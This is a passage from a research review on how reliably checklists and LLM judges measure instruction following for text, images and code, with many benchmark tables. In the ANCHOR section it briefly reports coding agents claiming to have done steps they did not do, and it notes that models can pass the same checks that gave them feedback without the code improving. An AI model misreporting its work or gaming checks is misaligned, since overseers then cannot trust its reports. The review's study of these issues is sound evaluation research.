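Splitting alone, with an ordinary average, accounts for 0.6 points of the 2.1-point lead over VQAScore, and the geometric mean adds the other 1.5. Part of that extra gain probably comes from how the images were labelled. Annotators ticked each atom that the image got right, and an image counted as correct only if every atom was ticked. The geometric mean follows almost the same rule. Nobody gave these images an overall verdict, so the test can't show which method would match one best.

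A high AUROC also doesn't mean that the scores match human rates. The geometric mean was higher than the percentage of images people judged fully correct for all eight generators. It was 44.6 for Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, although people judged only 31.0% of its images fully correct. The arithmetic mean was within two points of the human atom-level rate for six of the eight generators.

Soft-TIFA also stayed closer than VQAScore to its earlier level of agreement with people when the images were newer. Kamath and colleagues repeated the test with three Qwen judges, released in August 2024, January 2025 and September 2025. With VQAScore, each judge agreed less with people on images from generators released after it. The drop was smaller with Soft-TIFA, possibly because a question about one element depends less on the style of the whole picture. Newer images may also contain subtler errors, but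 both methods scored the same images. Kamath and colleagues warn that Soft-TIFA's agreement with people could fall in the same way over a longer period.

The results differ when people rate whole images. Ramos and colleagues compared the methods on three sets of these ratings, with Qwen3.5-27B as the judge throughout. The table gives the rank correlation with human ratings and, in the last column, the percentage of correct answers on NegBench, a multiple-choice test of captions that often mention something absent. The last two rows show Ramos and colleagues' own methods.

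| Method | GenAI-Bench | TIFA160 | RichHF-18K | NegBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidsonian Scene Graph | 0.549 | 0.673 | 0.594 | 34.7 |
| Soft-TIFA, arithmetic mean | 0.546 | 0.762 | 0.636 | 19.1 |
| VQAScore | 0.698 | 0.737 | 0.656 | 84.7 |
| Split questions, new scoring rule | 0.671 | 0.763 | 0.612 | 88.3 |
| New rule averaged with VQAScore | 0.720 | 0.780 | 0.667 | 86.9 |

VQAScore beats both older splitting methods on two of the three sets and loses to Soft-TIFA on TIFA160. It has a large lead on GenAI-Bench, about 0.15. VQAScore also does better with most judges on Winoground, where captions use the same words in a different order.

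The NegBench scores are low because the older splitting methods in this comparison treat "yes" as the right answer to every question. For "a bridge with no cars on it", the question list may include "Are there cars?", and a perfect picture then loses a point. For negated captions, 87% of the questions that Ramos and colleagues generated had "no" as the right answer.

Their rule has the judge answer each question twice, once from the image and once from the prompt alone, and scores how well the answers agree:

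agreement = P(yes | image) × P(yes | prompt) + P(no | image) × P(no | prompt)

Suppose the judge gives "yes" a probability of 0.05 based on the image and 0.02 based on the prompt, and gives "no" the rest in each case. The old rule scores the question 0.05, while the new one scores it 0.05 × 0.02 + 0.95 × 0.98, or about 0.93. Questions that the prompt doesn't clearly answer get less weight.

Averaging this score with VQAScore gave the best correlation on all three sets, though only the gain on GenAI-Bench was statistically significant. The two scores ordered 19% of the GenAI-Bench image pairs differently. On those pairs, the split score was right 47% of the time, VQAScore 53% and the average 60%. Each method evidently catches some errors that the other misses, which supports combining them more than replacing either one.

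Wiles and colleagues found a small advantage for splitting. Their metric, also called Gecko, and VQAScore both used Gemini Flash as the judge. Gecko's correlation with human judgements was 0.01 to 0.07 higher in all six comparisons that used scores, marked words or questions. When people chose between two images, VQAScore agreed with them slightly more often on existing prompts (73.1% against 72.2%), and Gecko did so on skill prompts (78.8% against 76.5%).

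### Judges of text

The results for text are also mixed. Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2025), in *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?*, had GPT-4o write checklists in six ways and tested them with eight judge models, ranging from models with 7 billion parameters to GPT-4o. The judges chose between pairs of responses from LLMBar, which includes many misleading pairs, and scored InFoBench responses from 1 to 5.

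Each judge assessed every case ten times without a checklist. Furuhashi and colleagues then tried using the checklist only where these verdicts were inconsistent. For example, if a judge voted seven to three for one response, a threshold of three would trigger the checklist and a threshold of four would not.

Eight judges and six kinds of checklist gave 48 combinations for each task. Using checklists selectively helped significantly in 20 of them when judges chose between responses, but in none when they gave scores from 1 to 5. Having no checklist was the worst option for six of the eight judges when they chose between responses, but for none when they gave scores.

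The 0 out of 48 result is weaker evidence against decomposed verification than it looks. The judges answered the checklist's questions and then gave their own overall verdict, so the experiment tested holistic judging with a checklist rather than a score computed from the answers. The human scores used for comparison were overall scores from Qin and colleagues' experts, whose correlation with each other was only 0.353 on the easy requests and 0.519 on the hard ones. A better method would have trouble showing its advantage against ratings this noisy. The checklists did help on LLMBar, where human annotators agree over 90% of the time.

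Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, reports seemingly stronger evidence against splitting, but tested whether a reference text supports an answer, not whether a response follows constraints. The judge receives a question, a reference and an answer, and labels the answer supported, partially supported or unsupported. A correct answer that leaves out part of the reference counts as partially supported.

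Zhang compared three main ways of doing this. The judge could split the answer into claims and check each against the reference, assess the answer as a whole with a short set of criteria, or split the reference into claims and check whether the answer covers each one. These are the accuracies in percent on ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions that have several correct answers:

| Judge | Split the answer | Judge the whole | Split the reference |
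|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.8 | 85.0 | 97.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71.5 | 81.0 | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 56.5 | 72.0 | 93.3 |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 55.0 | 69.8 | 86.8 |

Judging the whole answer beat splitting it by 7.25 to 15.5 points. But on TruthfulQA, where the wrong answers are mostly common misconceptions, splitting the answer was better by 0.5 to 3.25 points, and the difference was significant for two of the four judges.

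The difference makes sense because checking an answer's claims one by one finds misconceptions, which are among those claims, but not missing facts. One ASQA answer gave the date the Thirteenth Amendment was ratified but left out its passage through Congress, which the reference also covered. A judge that splits this answer finds one true claim and may well call the whole answer fully supported.

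A checklist for a request with many constraints is more like splitting the reference, because it starts from what the response should contain. A checklist made from the request can reveal both the wrong date and the missing addressee, whereas splitting the original invitation into claims would reveal only the wrong date. The ASQA results therefore mildly favour splitting for constraint following, provided the evaluator splits the request. The support is mild because Zhang made the incomplete answers by cutting reference answers in half, and a judge that checks coverage of the reference is bound to do well on those.

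### What could explain the mixed results

Much depends on who writes the questions. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RubricBench*, tested this with 1,147 pairs of responses for which people's preferences were known. Experts wrote a short checklist for each request without seeing the responses. The table shows how often several judges picked the response that people preferred, in percent:

| Judge | No list | Judge's own list | Human list |
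|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 40.2 | 46.7 | 73.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8 | 57.8 | 84.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5 | 54.6 | 82.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3 | 60.4 | 82.5 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9 | 59.3 | 84.2 |

The judges' own lists usually added a few points, and the human lists added more than 20 on top of that. The figures without a list are lower than they would be on ordinary pairs, because the team selected cases likely to expose the failures of holistic judges, such as a worse response that was longer or better formatted. This selection probably also widens the gap between the two kinds of list, but is unlikely to explain all of it.

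One request in RubricBench reads "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings", with no interest rate. Under the human list, a response should notice that the rate is missing and ask for it. The model's list covers the arithmetic, so a response that assumes 3% scores higher than one that asks, and splitting the judgement made the score worse here.

Five methods of generating lists recovered only 26% to 54% of the human items, and 54% to 76% of the items they generated matched no human one. These rates are much worse than those for XIFBench's lists, probably because RubricBench's experts included requirements that the request only implies. With Gemini 3 Flash as the judge, accuracy stayed at about 57% even when up to 32 generated lists were combined, whereas two randomly chosen human items per request gave 75.4%.

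Better ways to write the questions can help, though. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) repeatedly splits and refines the criteria. With GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B as judges, the resulting judgements agreed better with human preferences than those made with no criteria or with criteria generated by earlier methods.

Wiles and colleagues measured the effect of better questions for images. They started with TIFA and improved it in steps, recording the correlation with people's scores from 1 to 5:

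| Version | Existing prompts | Skill prompts |
|---|---|---|
| TIFA | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| One question for each important word | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| Also using the judge's probabilities | 0.42 | 0.37 |
| Also removing invented questions | 0.51 | 0.48 |

Removing questions with no basis in the prompt helped most, while making sure that the questions covered the prompt helped only slightly. This fits the RubricBench results, where many generated items had no human counterpart. It also helps explain why splitting does so well on GenEval 2, whose templates cannot omit or invent an atom.

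It is less clear whether the judge's strength matters. Malaquias Jr. argues that combining many considerations into one number takes a strong judge, while each yes/no verdict is simpler. If so, splitting should help weak judges most. Gunjal and colleagues found that, in medicine, seeing a list helped small judges most. But Furuhashi and colleagues found only slight gains for small judges on LLMBar, and in RubricBench, replacing the judges' own lists with human ones helped GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.1 by similar amounts.

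On GenAI-Bench, splitting even did more harm with the weaker judge. VQAScore led Soft-TIFA by 0.21 with Qwen3-VL-4B and by 0.15 with Qwen3.5-27B. A possible reason is that a weak judge gets more of the small questions wrong, and these mistakes add up under a poor scoring rule.

The way answers are turned into a score can matter as much as the questions. Ramos and colleagues scored the same questions in several ways on GenAI-Bench. Yes/no answers gave a correlation of 0.513, the probability of "yes" gave 0.546, and the agreement rule gave 0.668 before any weighting. Most of VQAScore's lead over split questions therefore came from the scoring rule rather than the splitting.

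Errors on single questions can also change the result of a comparison between models. In Qin and colleagues' test, GPT-4 agreed with the experts on most questions, but its answers led to the same result as theirs in only 59% of comparisons. In most of the others, either GPT-4 or the experts had a tie while the other favoured one model. GPT-4 reversed the order in just 3%. When two responses each meet nearly every constraint, one wrong answer is enough to create or break a tie.

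If the judge combines the answers itself, it may ignore them. In one RubricBench example, the user asked for complete code to paste into a program. The judge noted that one response was incomplete but still chose it for its better explanation. Failures like this are one reason accuracy reached only about 85% even with human-written lists. A fixed rule for combining the answers would have prevented this failure, but it would also keep the judge from making sensible exceptions.

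### What the human ratings measure

All these comparisons treat human ratings as the standard, but the ratings depend on how researchers collect them. On Wiles and colleagues' existing prompts, people rated Imagen significantly below the older Stable Diffusion 1.5 when they marked words or gave scores from 1 to 5, but significantly above it when they answered questions or compared images side by side. An automatic scorer's ranking of the two generators can match only one of these two results.

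Agreement improved when Wiles and colleagues kept only the 1,256 prompts on which raters disagreed least. On these, marking words and answering questions always ranked the generators in the same order. However, this filter removes prompts that users do write, such as "a futuristic sculpture", because people reasonably differ on them.

Even on the more reliable prompts, people's scores, marked words and answers each predicted their side-by-side choices only about 70% of the time. Gecko and VQAScore, using Gemini Flash, predicted such choices 72% to 79% of the time on the full sets. These results suggest that the best automatic scorers predict people's preferences about as well as other forms of human rating do, although the two sets of figures aren't strictly comparable because the prompts differ.

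A mistake in a checklist can also make a human rating wrong. For "a bridge with no cars on it", people gave the images from three of the four generators full marks both on the five-point scale and when they marked words. With yes/no questions, the same images got only 0.5, because the list asked whether there were cars and counted the correct answer, "no", as a failure. An automatic method that used the same list would have agreed closely with this human score because it would have made the same mistake.

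Overall scores can fail in the opposite way, by not reflecting requirements the user stated. Furuhashi and colleagues removed checklist items one at a time and called an item negative if the judge's score moved closer to the human score without it. In the InFoBench sample, 75 of the 102 negative items they examined had an equivalent in the human-written checklist, compared with 29 of the 56 positive ones. So the items that seemed to harm agreement were more likely to be ones an expert had considered part of the request.

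Furuhashi and colleagues take this as a sign that human scores are inconsistent and need clearer criteria. Another explanation is that the judge in this analysis, the small Qwen2.5-7B, answered some good questions wrongly, which would also make removing them look helpful. Either way, a low correlation with overall scores is a poor reason to delete a question about something the user asked for. A better test of whether a checklist measures constraint following is to have some people check the list against the request, then compare its verdicts with other people's verdicts on the same constraints. Overall ratings are the right comparison for a score meant to predict which response people will prefer.

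## How far verdicts on single constraints can be trusted

Lee and colleagues built MCJudgeBench to test how often a judge's verdicts on single constraints match people's. It has 141 requests from InFoBench and ComplexBench, with 653 constraints in total. A small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, wrote one response to each request, because a stronger model would have produced few failures for the judges to find. People then labelled each constraint "yes", "partial" or "no".

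A judge receives a request, a response and the list of constraints, and labels each constraint "yes" or "no". For example, one request is for two grammatical sentences that avoid the letter "e", and the response is "Sunlight glows on a still pond. A fox hops near a lone tree." The response gets a "yes" for the number of sentences, a "yes" for grammar and a "no" for the letter, which appears in "near", "lone" and "tree".

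### Barely better than always saying yes

A judge that always returned "yes" would be right on 85.0% of these constraints, because people labelled only 65 of them "no" and 33 "partial". The best real judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 85.8%, about five more constraints.

Macro-F1 separates useful judges from this one that always answers "yes", which scores only 0.31 because its F1 is 0 for both "no" and "partial". Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached the highest macro-F1, 0.637, even though it was right on only 82.8% of constraints. It found failures that the constant "yes" judge can't, but it must also have marked down some constraints that people considered satisfied.

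A macro-F1 of 0.637 still isn't high. The judges identified "yes" well, "no" less well and "partial" worst. Most of them labelled a partly met constraint "yes" more often than "partial". Only 33 constraints were partly met, so a few verdicts can noticeably change the score for "partial", but the pattern was similar across judges.

An LLM judge limited to yes/no labels still has to choose one for a half-met constraint, and it will probably choose "yes" too often. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) defends yes/no labels because people can apply them reproducibly, while grades require a scale and more subjective calibration. That is a good reason to prefer yes/no labels when people do the labeling.

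### Repeated runs and rewordings

Lee and colleagues also tested whether judges give the same verdict twice. They ran each judge five times on identical input, using a setting that lets its output vary. Then they removed that variation and changed the input in ways that shouldn't matter, by reordering the constraints, formatting the list differently or rearranging the sections of the judge's prompt. They also had a model paraphrase or reorganise the responses, and people kept the 201 of 282 rewrites that left every label unchanged.

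The last three columns of the table below give the percentage of verdicts that changed. For the five runs, a constraint counts as changed if even one run gave it a different label.

| Judge | Right (%) | Macro-F1 | Five runs | Changed prompt | Changed response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 77.5 | 0.592 | 9.5 | 9.0 | 7.5 |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning | 80.9 | 0.616 | 14.7 | 8.6 | 7.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.1 | 0.607 | 5.7 | 6.4 | 5.0 |
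| Claude Sonnet 4.6, reasoning | 82.8 | 0.637 | 5.2 | 6.2 | 4.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 82.2 | 0.585 | 2.9 | 5.7 | 4.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, reasoning | 84.8 | 0.603 | 14.1 | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, reasoning | 85.8 | 0.598 | 6.6 | 2.9 | 4.0 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 85.3 | 0.529 | 24.2 | 6.3 | 3.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 77.0 | 0.441 | 35.4 | 10.5 | 4.5 |

Reasoning raised macro-F1 for all four judges tested both with and without it, including Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. But three of the four became less stable over repeated runs, and only Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved on every measure. Reasoning may lead a judge to reconsider borderline constraints and reach different conclusions on different runs.

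The figures for five runs overstate how much any two runs disagree, because a constraint is counted even if only one of its five verdicts differs. For Claude Haiku 4.5 with reasoning, the figure was 14% across five runs, but any two runs disagreed on about 7% of constraints. Changes to the prompt or response corrected wrong verdicts about as often as they made right ones wrong, so they mostly add noise. Llama 3.2 3B often failed to return its labels in the required format, and if those failures count as changes, its figure for changed prompts rises from 10.5% to 27.6%.

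A judge can repeat the same mistake every time, so consistent verdicts aren't necessarily accurate. In *Rubricon* (2026), GPT-5 mini gave the same verdict on 97.2% of expert-written criteria over eight runs, but its agreement with the experts, like that of three other judges, depended on which of two prompts it received.

### Three judges on the same responses

Changing the judge has a larger effect on scores than running one judge again. Xu and colleagues had three judges score identical responses from 14 models in the part of ComplexIF that covers things like tone and persona. These are some of the task-level rates, in percent:

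| Model that wrote the responses | Judge: Claude Opus 4.6 | Judge: GPT-5.5 | Judge: GPT-OSS 120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82.0 | 73.3 | 74.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.0 | 71.7 | 71.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 76.8 | 68.1 | 69.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 74.1 | 66.7 | 68.4 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 55.3 | 48.0 | 55.5 |
| Average of all 14 | 68.1 | 61.2 | 64.3 |

The gap between a model's highest and lowest scores across judges averaged 7.1 points and reached 8.7. Yet the judges ranked the models almost identically, with correlations of at least 0.97. Comparing models under one judge is therefore safe, but comparing scores from different judges is risky. For example, one judge gives 74.1% to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and another gives 73.3% to Claude Opus 4.6, although every judge puts Opus ahead by about six to eight points.

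The judges agreed much less on single items than on the rankings. Any two judges gave the same verdict on 94–96% of all items, but a program had decided some of those for every judge. On the rest, they agreed 93–95% of the time. Each judge passed about 90% of those items, so two judges would agree on about 85% by chance, and kappa, which corrects for this, was only 0.53 to 0.64. Even the closest pair disagreed on about one judged item in 18. Over thousands of items these disagreements largely cancel out, which would explain why the rankings were stable.

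GPT-OSS 120B was both a judge and one of the 14 models evaluated. It gave itself 2.8 points more than the other judges did on average, but it gave Qwen3.5 4B 3.9 points more, so Xu and colleagues found no clear sign that it favours itself. It seems to score weak models higher and strong models lower than the other judges do. Comparing the judges only with each other can't show which is most accurate.

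The choice of judge can matter even more. *RubricEval* had three judges score one small model's responses to CFBench requests. When each judge received the whole list of constraints and answered without reasoning, GPT-4o marked 80% of them as met and GPT-5.1 marked 55%.

### Images

A judge's accuracy also depends on what it checks. Hayes, Goldblum and colleagues (2025), in *FineGRAIN*, sorted the mistakes of image generators into 27 types, such as wrong counts, wrong textures and garbled text. They wrote 25 to 30 prompts for each type and ran them through five generators, and a person marked each image as a success or a failure. In their method, a language model turns the prompt into an open question, such as "How many dogs are in this image?" A vision-language model answers it, and the language model compares the answer with the prompt.

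This method matched human judgments on 67.4% of images, compared with 57.7% for VQAScore with a pass mark of 0.9. It did best on counting and long text, but matched human judgments less than half the time on surreal scenes. VQAScore did best at checking whether objects had the right colours (84%), but was right less than 30% of the time on text.

These results look less impressive when compared with a judge that always returns the same verdict. People marked every image in the counting and long-text categories as a failure, so a judge that always returned "failed" would have been perfect there. They passed 84% of the images in the colour category, so always returning "passed" would have equalled VQAScore's result. Over all 27 types, always returning "failed" would have matched people about 67% of the time.

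But Hayes and colleagues also state that they compared the methods only on prompts where at least one generator succeeded and at least one failed. That filter would change these baselines and should have removed the counting and long-text categories, so it is hard to tell how much of the accuracy on each type reflects skill at checking it.

They also found that, on some types of mistake, the vision-language model did worse when it was also given the original prompt, because it became more likely to confirm that the image matched. "How many dogs are there?" is therefore probably a safer question than "Are there three dogs?", though most checklists use the second kind. The model also missed distorted bodies, and sometimes explained them as optical illusions. In a separate test, three vision-language models using tailored questions were right on 74% to 77% of images, with few significant differences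 between them. The 93% agreement in Ban and colleagues' check suggests that newer judges can do better.

### Code

For code, the best check of a judge comes from *ANCHOR* (Zhu, Lei and colleagues, 2026), which tests coding agents on real software projects. Its constraints often concern how the agent works, for example that it must reproduce a bug before changing any code. Five experienced engineers labelled 480 checklist items, and the judge agreed with their majority on 89.4% of them (kappa = 0.78). The engineers agreed with each other only slightly more (kappa = 0.83).

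Agreement was highest on items that come down to a fixed check, such as which files the agent changed (0.86). It was lowest on items about the order of steps or the priority of one constraint over another (0.69). The judge and the engineers disagreed on about 50 items, and most of these disagreements fall into a few patterns:

| Pattern | Share of disagreements |
|---|---|
| The judge passes an item when the agent did only part of it | 41.2% |
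| The judge accepts the right steps in the wrong order | 26.7% |
| The judge believes the agent's report of something it didn't do | 19.4% |
| Other | 12.7% |

In all three named patterns, the judge is too lenient. For example, if the agent has to report the changed files, the commands it ran and the test results, the judge may pass a report that leaves out the commands. This is the same mistake as reading "partial" as "yes" in MCJudgeBench. Splitting the constraint into three questions, one per item, would probably prevent it.

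Long records make judging harder too. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), three annotators labelled 200 runs of coding agents. Judges agreed well with the annotators on narrow questions, such as which files an agent read, but struggled to tell whether it had followed its instructions, which required tracking everything it did across a long log.

For text, *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026) reports agreement of 0.82 between the judge, GPT-4o-mini, and an annotator on 250 responses, and 0.94 between two annotators. People still agree with each other more than with the judge, though the size of the gap varies.

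### What a few wrong verdicts do to 20 constraints

Even rare errors on single constraints add up. If a judge has a 2% chance of wrongly failing each satisfied constraint, and its errors are independent, a response that meets all 20 constraints passes only 67% of the time (0.98²⁰).

Errors in the other direction can hide this loss. Suppose a model meets each of the 20 constraints with a probability of 95%, independently of the others. It then fully satisfies 0.95²⁰, or 35.8%, of requests. Suppose the judge wrongly fails 2% of satisfied constraints and wrongly passes 40% of failed ones. The probability of a "yes" on any constraint is

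0.95 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.951

The measured task-level rate is 0.951²⁰, or 36.6%, which is close to the true rate of 0.95²⁰, or 35.8%. But the probability that a response meets all 20 constraints and also gets 20 yeses is (0.95 × 0.98)²⁰, or 23.9%, so only 65% of the responses that pass (23.9/36.6) are fully correct.

The next table compares this judge with a lenient and a strict one. All three give a wrong verdict on about 4% of constraints.

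| Judge | Satisfied constraints wrongly failed | Failed constraints wrongly passed | Measured constraint-level rate | Measured task-level rate | Passing responses that are fully correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 1% | 60% | 97.1% | 54.9% | 53% |
| Balanced | 2% | 40% | 95.1% | 36.6% | 65% |
| Strict | 3% | 20% | 93.2% | 24.2% | 81% |
| No errors | 0% | 0% | 95.0% | 35.8% | 100% |

The measured constraint-level rates differ by only four points, but the task-level rates range from 24% to 55%. A judge's overall accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how well it estimates a task-level rate. The estimate depends on the balance between the judge's two kinds of error, which papers should report separately. The real effect is probably smaller than in this example, because failures and judging errors both tend to cluster in certain responses, but real judges often have error rates above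 4%.

With the balanced judge, 98% of "yes" verdicts are right but only 61% of "no" verdicts are, because satisfied constraints are much more common than failed ones. Someone reading a single response can quickly recheck the one or two constraints marked "no". A response with 20 yeses and no failures is more dangerous, because about a third of the time at least one "yes" is wrong, and the reader can't tell which to recheck.

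A constant error rate does less harm to comparisons between models. The balanced judge shrinks every difference in constraint-level rates to 58% of its true size (0.98 + 0.60 − 1), but it doesn't change the models' order. The order can change if the judge is more lenient with one model than another, for instance because that model writes longer or more polished responses.

### Remedies with measured effects

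The simplest remedy is to let a program check every constraint it can. Some model judges are surprisingly weak at certain mechanical checks. In *RubricEval*, GPT-4o judged 61% of constraints about order correctly and 67% of those about format structure, while GPT-OSS 120B reached 95% and 86%.

Another common recommendation is to ask the judge about one constraint at a time. When the judge reasoned first, this raised balanced accuracy in *RubricEval* from 70.4% to 82.2% for GPT-4.1 and from 69.9% to 77.4% for Qwen2.5-32B. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of satisfied constraints that a judge marks as satisfied and the share of failed ones that it marks as failed, so a judge that always answers "yes" scores 50%. Separate questions and reasoning together also narrowed the 25-point gap between judges on CFBench to 12 points.

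However, the test's design favours this method. It includes only constraints on which four judges disagreed when they saw the whole list, and its reference labels come from models that then judged those constraints one at a time. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found no clear difference between the two methods for any of three judges on RiceChem, a set of graded chemistry answers. Ban and colleagues found a single call slightly more accurate for images. Separate calls are probably worth making for disputed constraints, but not always for easy ones.

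The evidence that reasoning helps is more consistent. In *RubricEval*, it added 7 to 9 points of balanced accuracy, whether the judge saw one constraint or the whole list. In the older test by Ferraz and colleagues, where GPT-4-Turbo judged one constraint at a time, reasoning raised its F1 on failed constraints from 54.8% to 65.5%. However, MCJudgeBench shows that reasoning can make verdicts less stable.

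Using several judges helps most when they all agree. On 506 difficult cases in *RubricEval*, four judges were right 96.6% of the time when they were unanimous. When they disagreed, the majority was right only 69.5% of the time, less often than the best single judge (79.9%). Accuracy on these disagreements rose to 85.4% when two more models read the judges' reasons and decided. Evaluators can therefore use a panel better by accepting unanimous verdicts and sending the rest to a person than by counting votes.

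It is also possible to correct a total without correcting any single verdict. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends having people label a sample, measuring the judge's two error rates on it, and adjusting the score:

corrected rate = (measured rate + b − 1) / (a + b − 1)

Here a is the share of satisfied constraints that the judge passes, and b is the share of unsatisfied constraints that it fails. For the lenient judge above, this gives (0.9705 + 0.40 − 1)/(0.99 + 0.40 − 1) = 0.95, which matches the true 95%.

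The values of a and b are only estimates, and dividing by a small number magnifies their errors. When *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applied this correction to win rates, the confidence intervals were too wide to be of much use. Other ways of combining human and model verdicts gave intervals of moderate width that still covered the true value.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against reusing one model's error rates for another. Suppose an evaluator measures the balanced judge's error rates on one model's responses, where it wrongly fails 2% of satisfied constraints, but the judge wrongly fails 4% of a second model's. If the second model also has a true rate of 95%, its measured rate is 93.2% and its corrected rate is 91.7%, so the correction makes the error larger. Labelling a sample of each model's responses avoids this but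 takes more human work.

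## Whether passing every check means the request was met

Even correct verdicts show only whether a response meets the constraints on the list. Suppose a model writes, "Dear retailers, we cordially invite you to the presentation of our new collection on 4 May. The event takes place at our showroom. We look forward to your reply." This invitation meets all five of the company's constraints, but it gives no starting time, so the retailers don't know when to come.

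Defenders of lists say that a complete list would amount to the request, so someone should add a question about the time. Critics reply that every list will leave something out. Both can be right, because nobody can write down in advance everything a user could object to. The dispute is therefore about how much ordinary lists leave out, and whether training a model to pass them makes it worse at what they omit.

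### Added instructions and working code

A list of style constraints for code leaves out the most important requirement, that the program works. In SWE-IF, Zhong and colleagues measured both whether programs worked and whether they met such constraints. They took 1,140 practical programming tasks and 1,055 contest problems from two existing benchmarks with unit tests, and added five VeriCode instructions to each task or problem. Claude 4 Opus chose instructions that suited the task and didn't conflict with one another. Two of the researchers reviewed 500 of its choices and accepted them all.

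They tested 31 models but excluded seven from the contest-problem results because those models too often failed to return complete answers. The models either received all five instructions at once, or first solved the task and then revised their code as the instructions arrived one at a time. They measured how often the code worked using pass@1, the share of tasks on which a model's first program passes the unit tests.

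| | Practical tasks | Contest problems |
|---|---|---|
| Best task-level rate, all at once | 46.75% (Claude 4 Opus) | 40.95% (GPT-5) |
| Best task-level rate, one at a time | 48.51% (GPT-5) | 50.14% (GPT-5) |
| Average fall in pass@1, all at once | 5.85% | 6.61% |
| Average fall in pass@1, one at a time | 9.5% | 9.9% |

The falls are relative to each model's score without added instructions, so the 5.85% fall on the practical tasks is just under three percentage points. o4-mini had one of the larger falls, from 52.3% to about 47.3%. A few models improved, including Claude 4 Opus on the practical tasks.

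Revising the code one instruction at a time helped models follow the instructions but broke more programs. Models followed the first instruction best when they received all five together, and the last one best when the instructions arrived separately. This suggests that a model working on the newest instruction sometimes damages its earlier work. An evaluator who checked only the five instructions would prefer giving them one at a time and would not notice that more programs broke.

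A small part of the fall may come from the tests. One instruction asks for pathlib, Python's newer file library. Zhong and colleagues warn that tests which simulate the older way of opening files can fail correct code that uses pathlib. But only 2.2% of the instructions in the practical tasks are about libraries, so this problem can't explain much of the fall.

CIFE's joint score, which also requires working code, confirms that meeting the constraints and solving the problem are separate achievements. But they don't have to conflict. *Intent Coding* (Fang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) improved both in three small, older models without further training. At each step, the method compares the model's predictions for the next piece of code with and without the user's request, and strengthens whatever the request changes. With this method, DeepSeek-Coder met all the constraints on 39% of tasks,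 up from 23%, and solved 59.8% of the problems in HumanEval, a common coding test, up from 48.2%. However, the constraints were things like the length of the list a function returns, which are part of the program's job and so less likely to interfere with it than rules about style.

### Which combination people prefer

Zhong and colleagues then compared their scores with ratings from the coding section of LMArena, the public leaderboard formerly called Chatbot Arena. The ratings come from more than 800,000 votes. For each model, they combined the share of original problems it solved with the share of instructions it followed when given just one:

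score = α × instruction following + (1 − α) × working code

On the practical tasks, the score matched the ratings best at α = 0.4 by Pearson's correlation, which compares the values, and at α = 0.7 by Spearman's, which compares only their order. Pearson's correlation, calculated from the scores and ratings in the paper, is about 0.66 for working code alone, 0.70 for instruction following alone, and 0.75 for the best mixture. A mixture was also best for the contest problems, but working code alone did better there than instruction following alone.

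This is fairly good evidence that people care about both. The exact weights mean less, because the researchers chose them to fit the ratings of about 30 models, and the voters were judging answers to their own requests, not to these tasks. A correlation of 0.75 also leaves over 40% of the variation in ratings unexplained.

Adding unit tests to the style checks predicted preferences better than either kind of check did alone. This gives some support to per-constraint checking, since unit tests are also fixed checks. But it doesn't show that a program passing both kinds would satisfy its user. Zhong and colleagues say their verifiers can't check for good design, ease of maintenance or elegance.

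### Feedback from the same checks

Users rarely have to accept a first attempt. MultiCodeIF, the test introduced in *A Hierarchical and Evolvable Benchmark for Fine-Grained Code Instruction Following*, measures what happens when a model gets feedback. It has 2,021 tasks in 14 programming languages. When the code broke a constraint, the model received its previous code, the constraint it had broken and the original request, and tried again. These are the percentages of tasks on which the code met the constraints:

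| Rounds of feedback | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 63.0 | 71.2 | 76.5 | 82.3 | 83.4 |
| GPT-4o | 62.1 | 70.6 | 74.2 | 77.6 | 78.6 |

The gains are large and support the claim that itemised verdicts are useful for repairs. But the same automatic checks supplied both the feedback and the final score, so the experiment shows that models can pass a check after learning that they failed it, not that the code got better. The score doesn't measure whether the code still works, and SWE-IF suggests that repeated revision can break it.

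Repeated attempts also give a lenient judge more chances to wrongly pass a response. In MultiCodeIF, GPT-4 Turbo judges the more abstract constraints. If a judge had an independent 10% chance of wrongly passing each failed attempt, it would pass 34% of the responses that never improved over four more attempts (1 − 0.9⁴). A fairer test would use one set of checks to give feedback and another to score the final code.

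### Popular images and faithful images

For images, Ban and colleagues compared their checklist scores with users' votes on the leaderboard that supplied their prompts. The table shows all 11 generators they tested:

| Image generator | Faithfulness on Arena-T2I Hard | Rank on the public leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Image | 0.855 | 3 |
| Grok Imagine | 0.849 | 8 |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 0.796 | 4 |
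| Recraft V4 | 0.787 | 29 |
| Wan 2.6 | 0.768 | 21 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 0.768 | 14 |
| GPT-Image-1 | 0.722 | 27 |
| Imagen 4 Ultra | 0.680 | 17 |
| Imagen 4 | 0.659 | 22 |
| Hunyuan Image 3.0 | 0.609 | 15 |
| Ideogram 3 | 0.523 | 42 |
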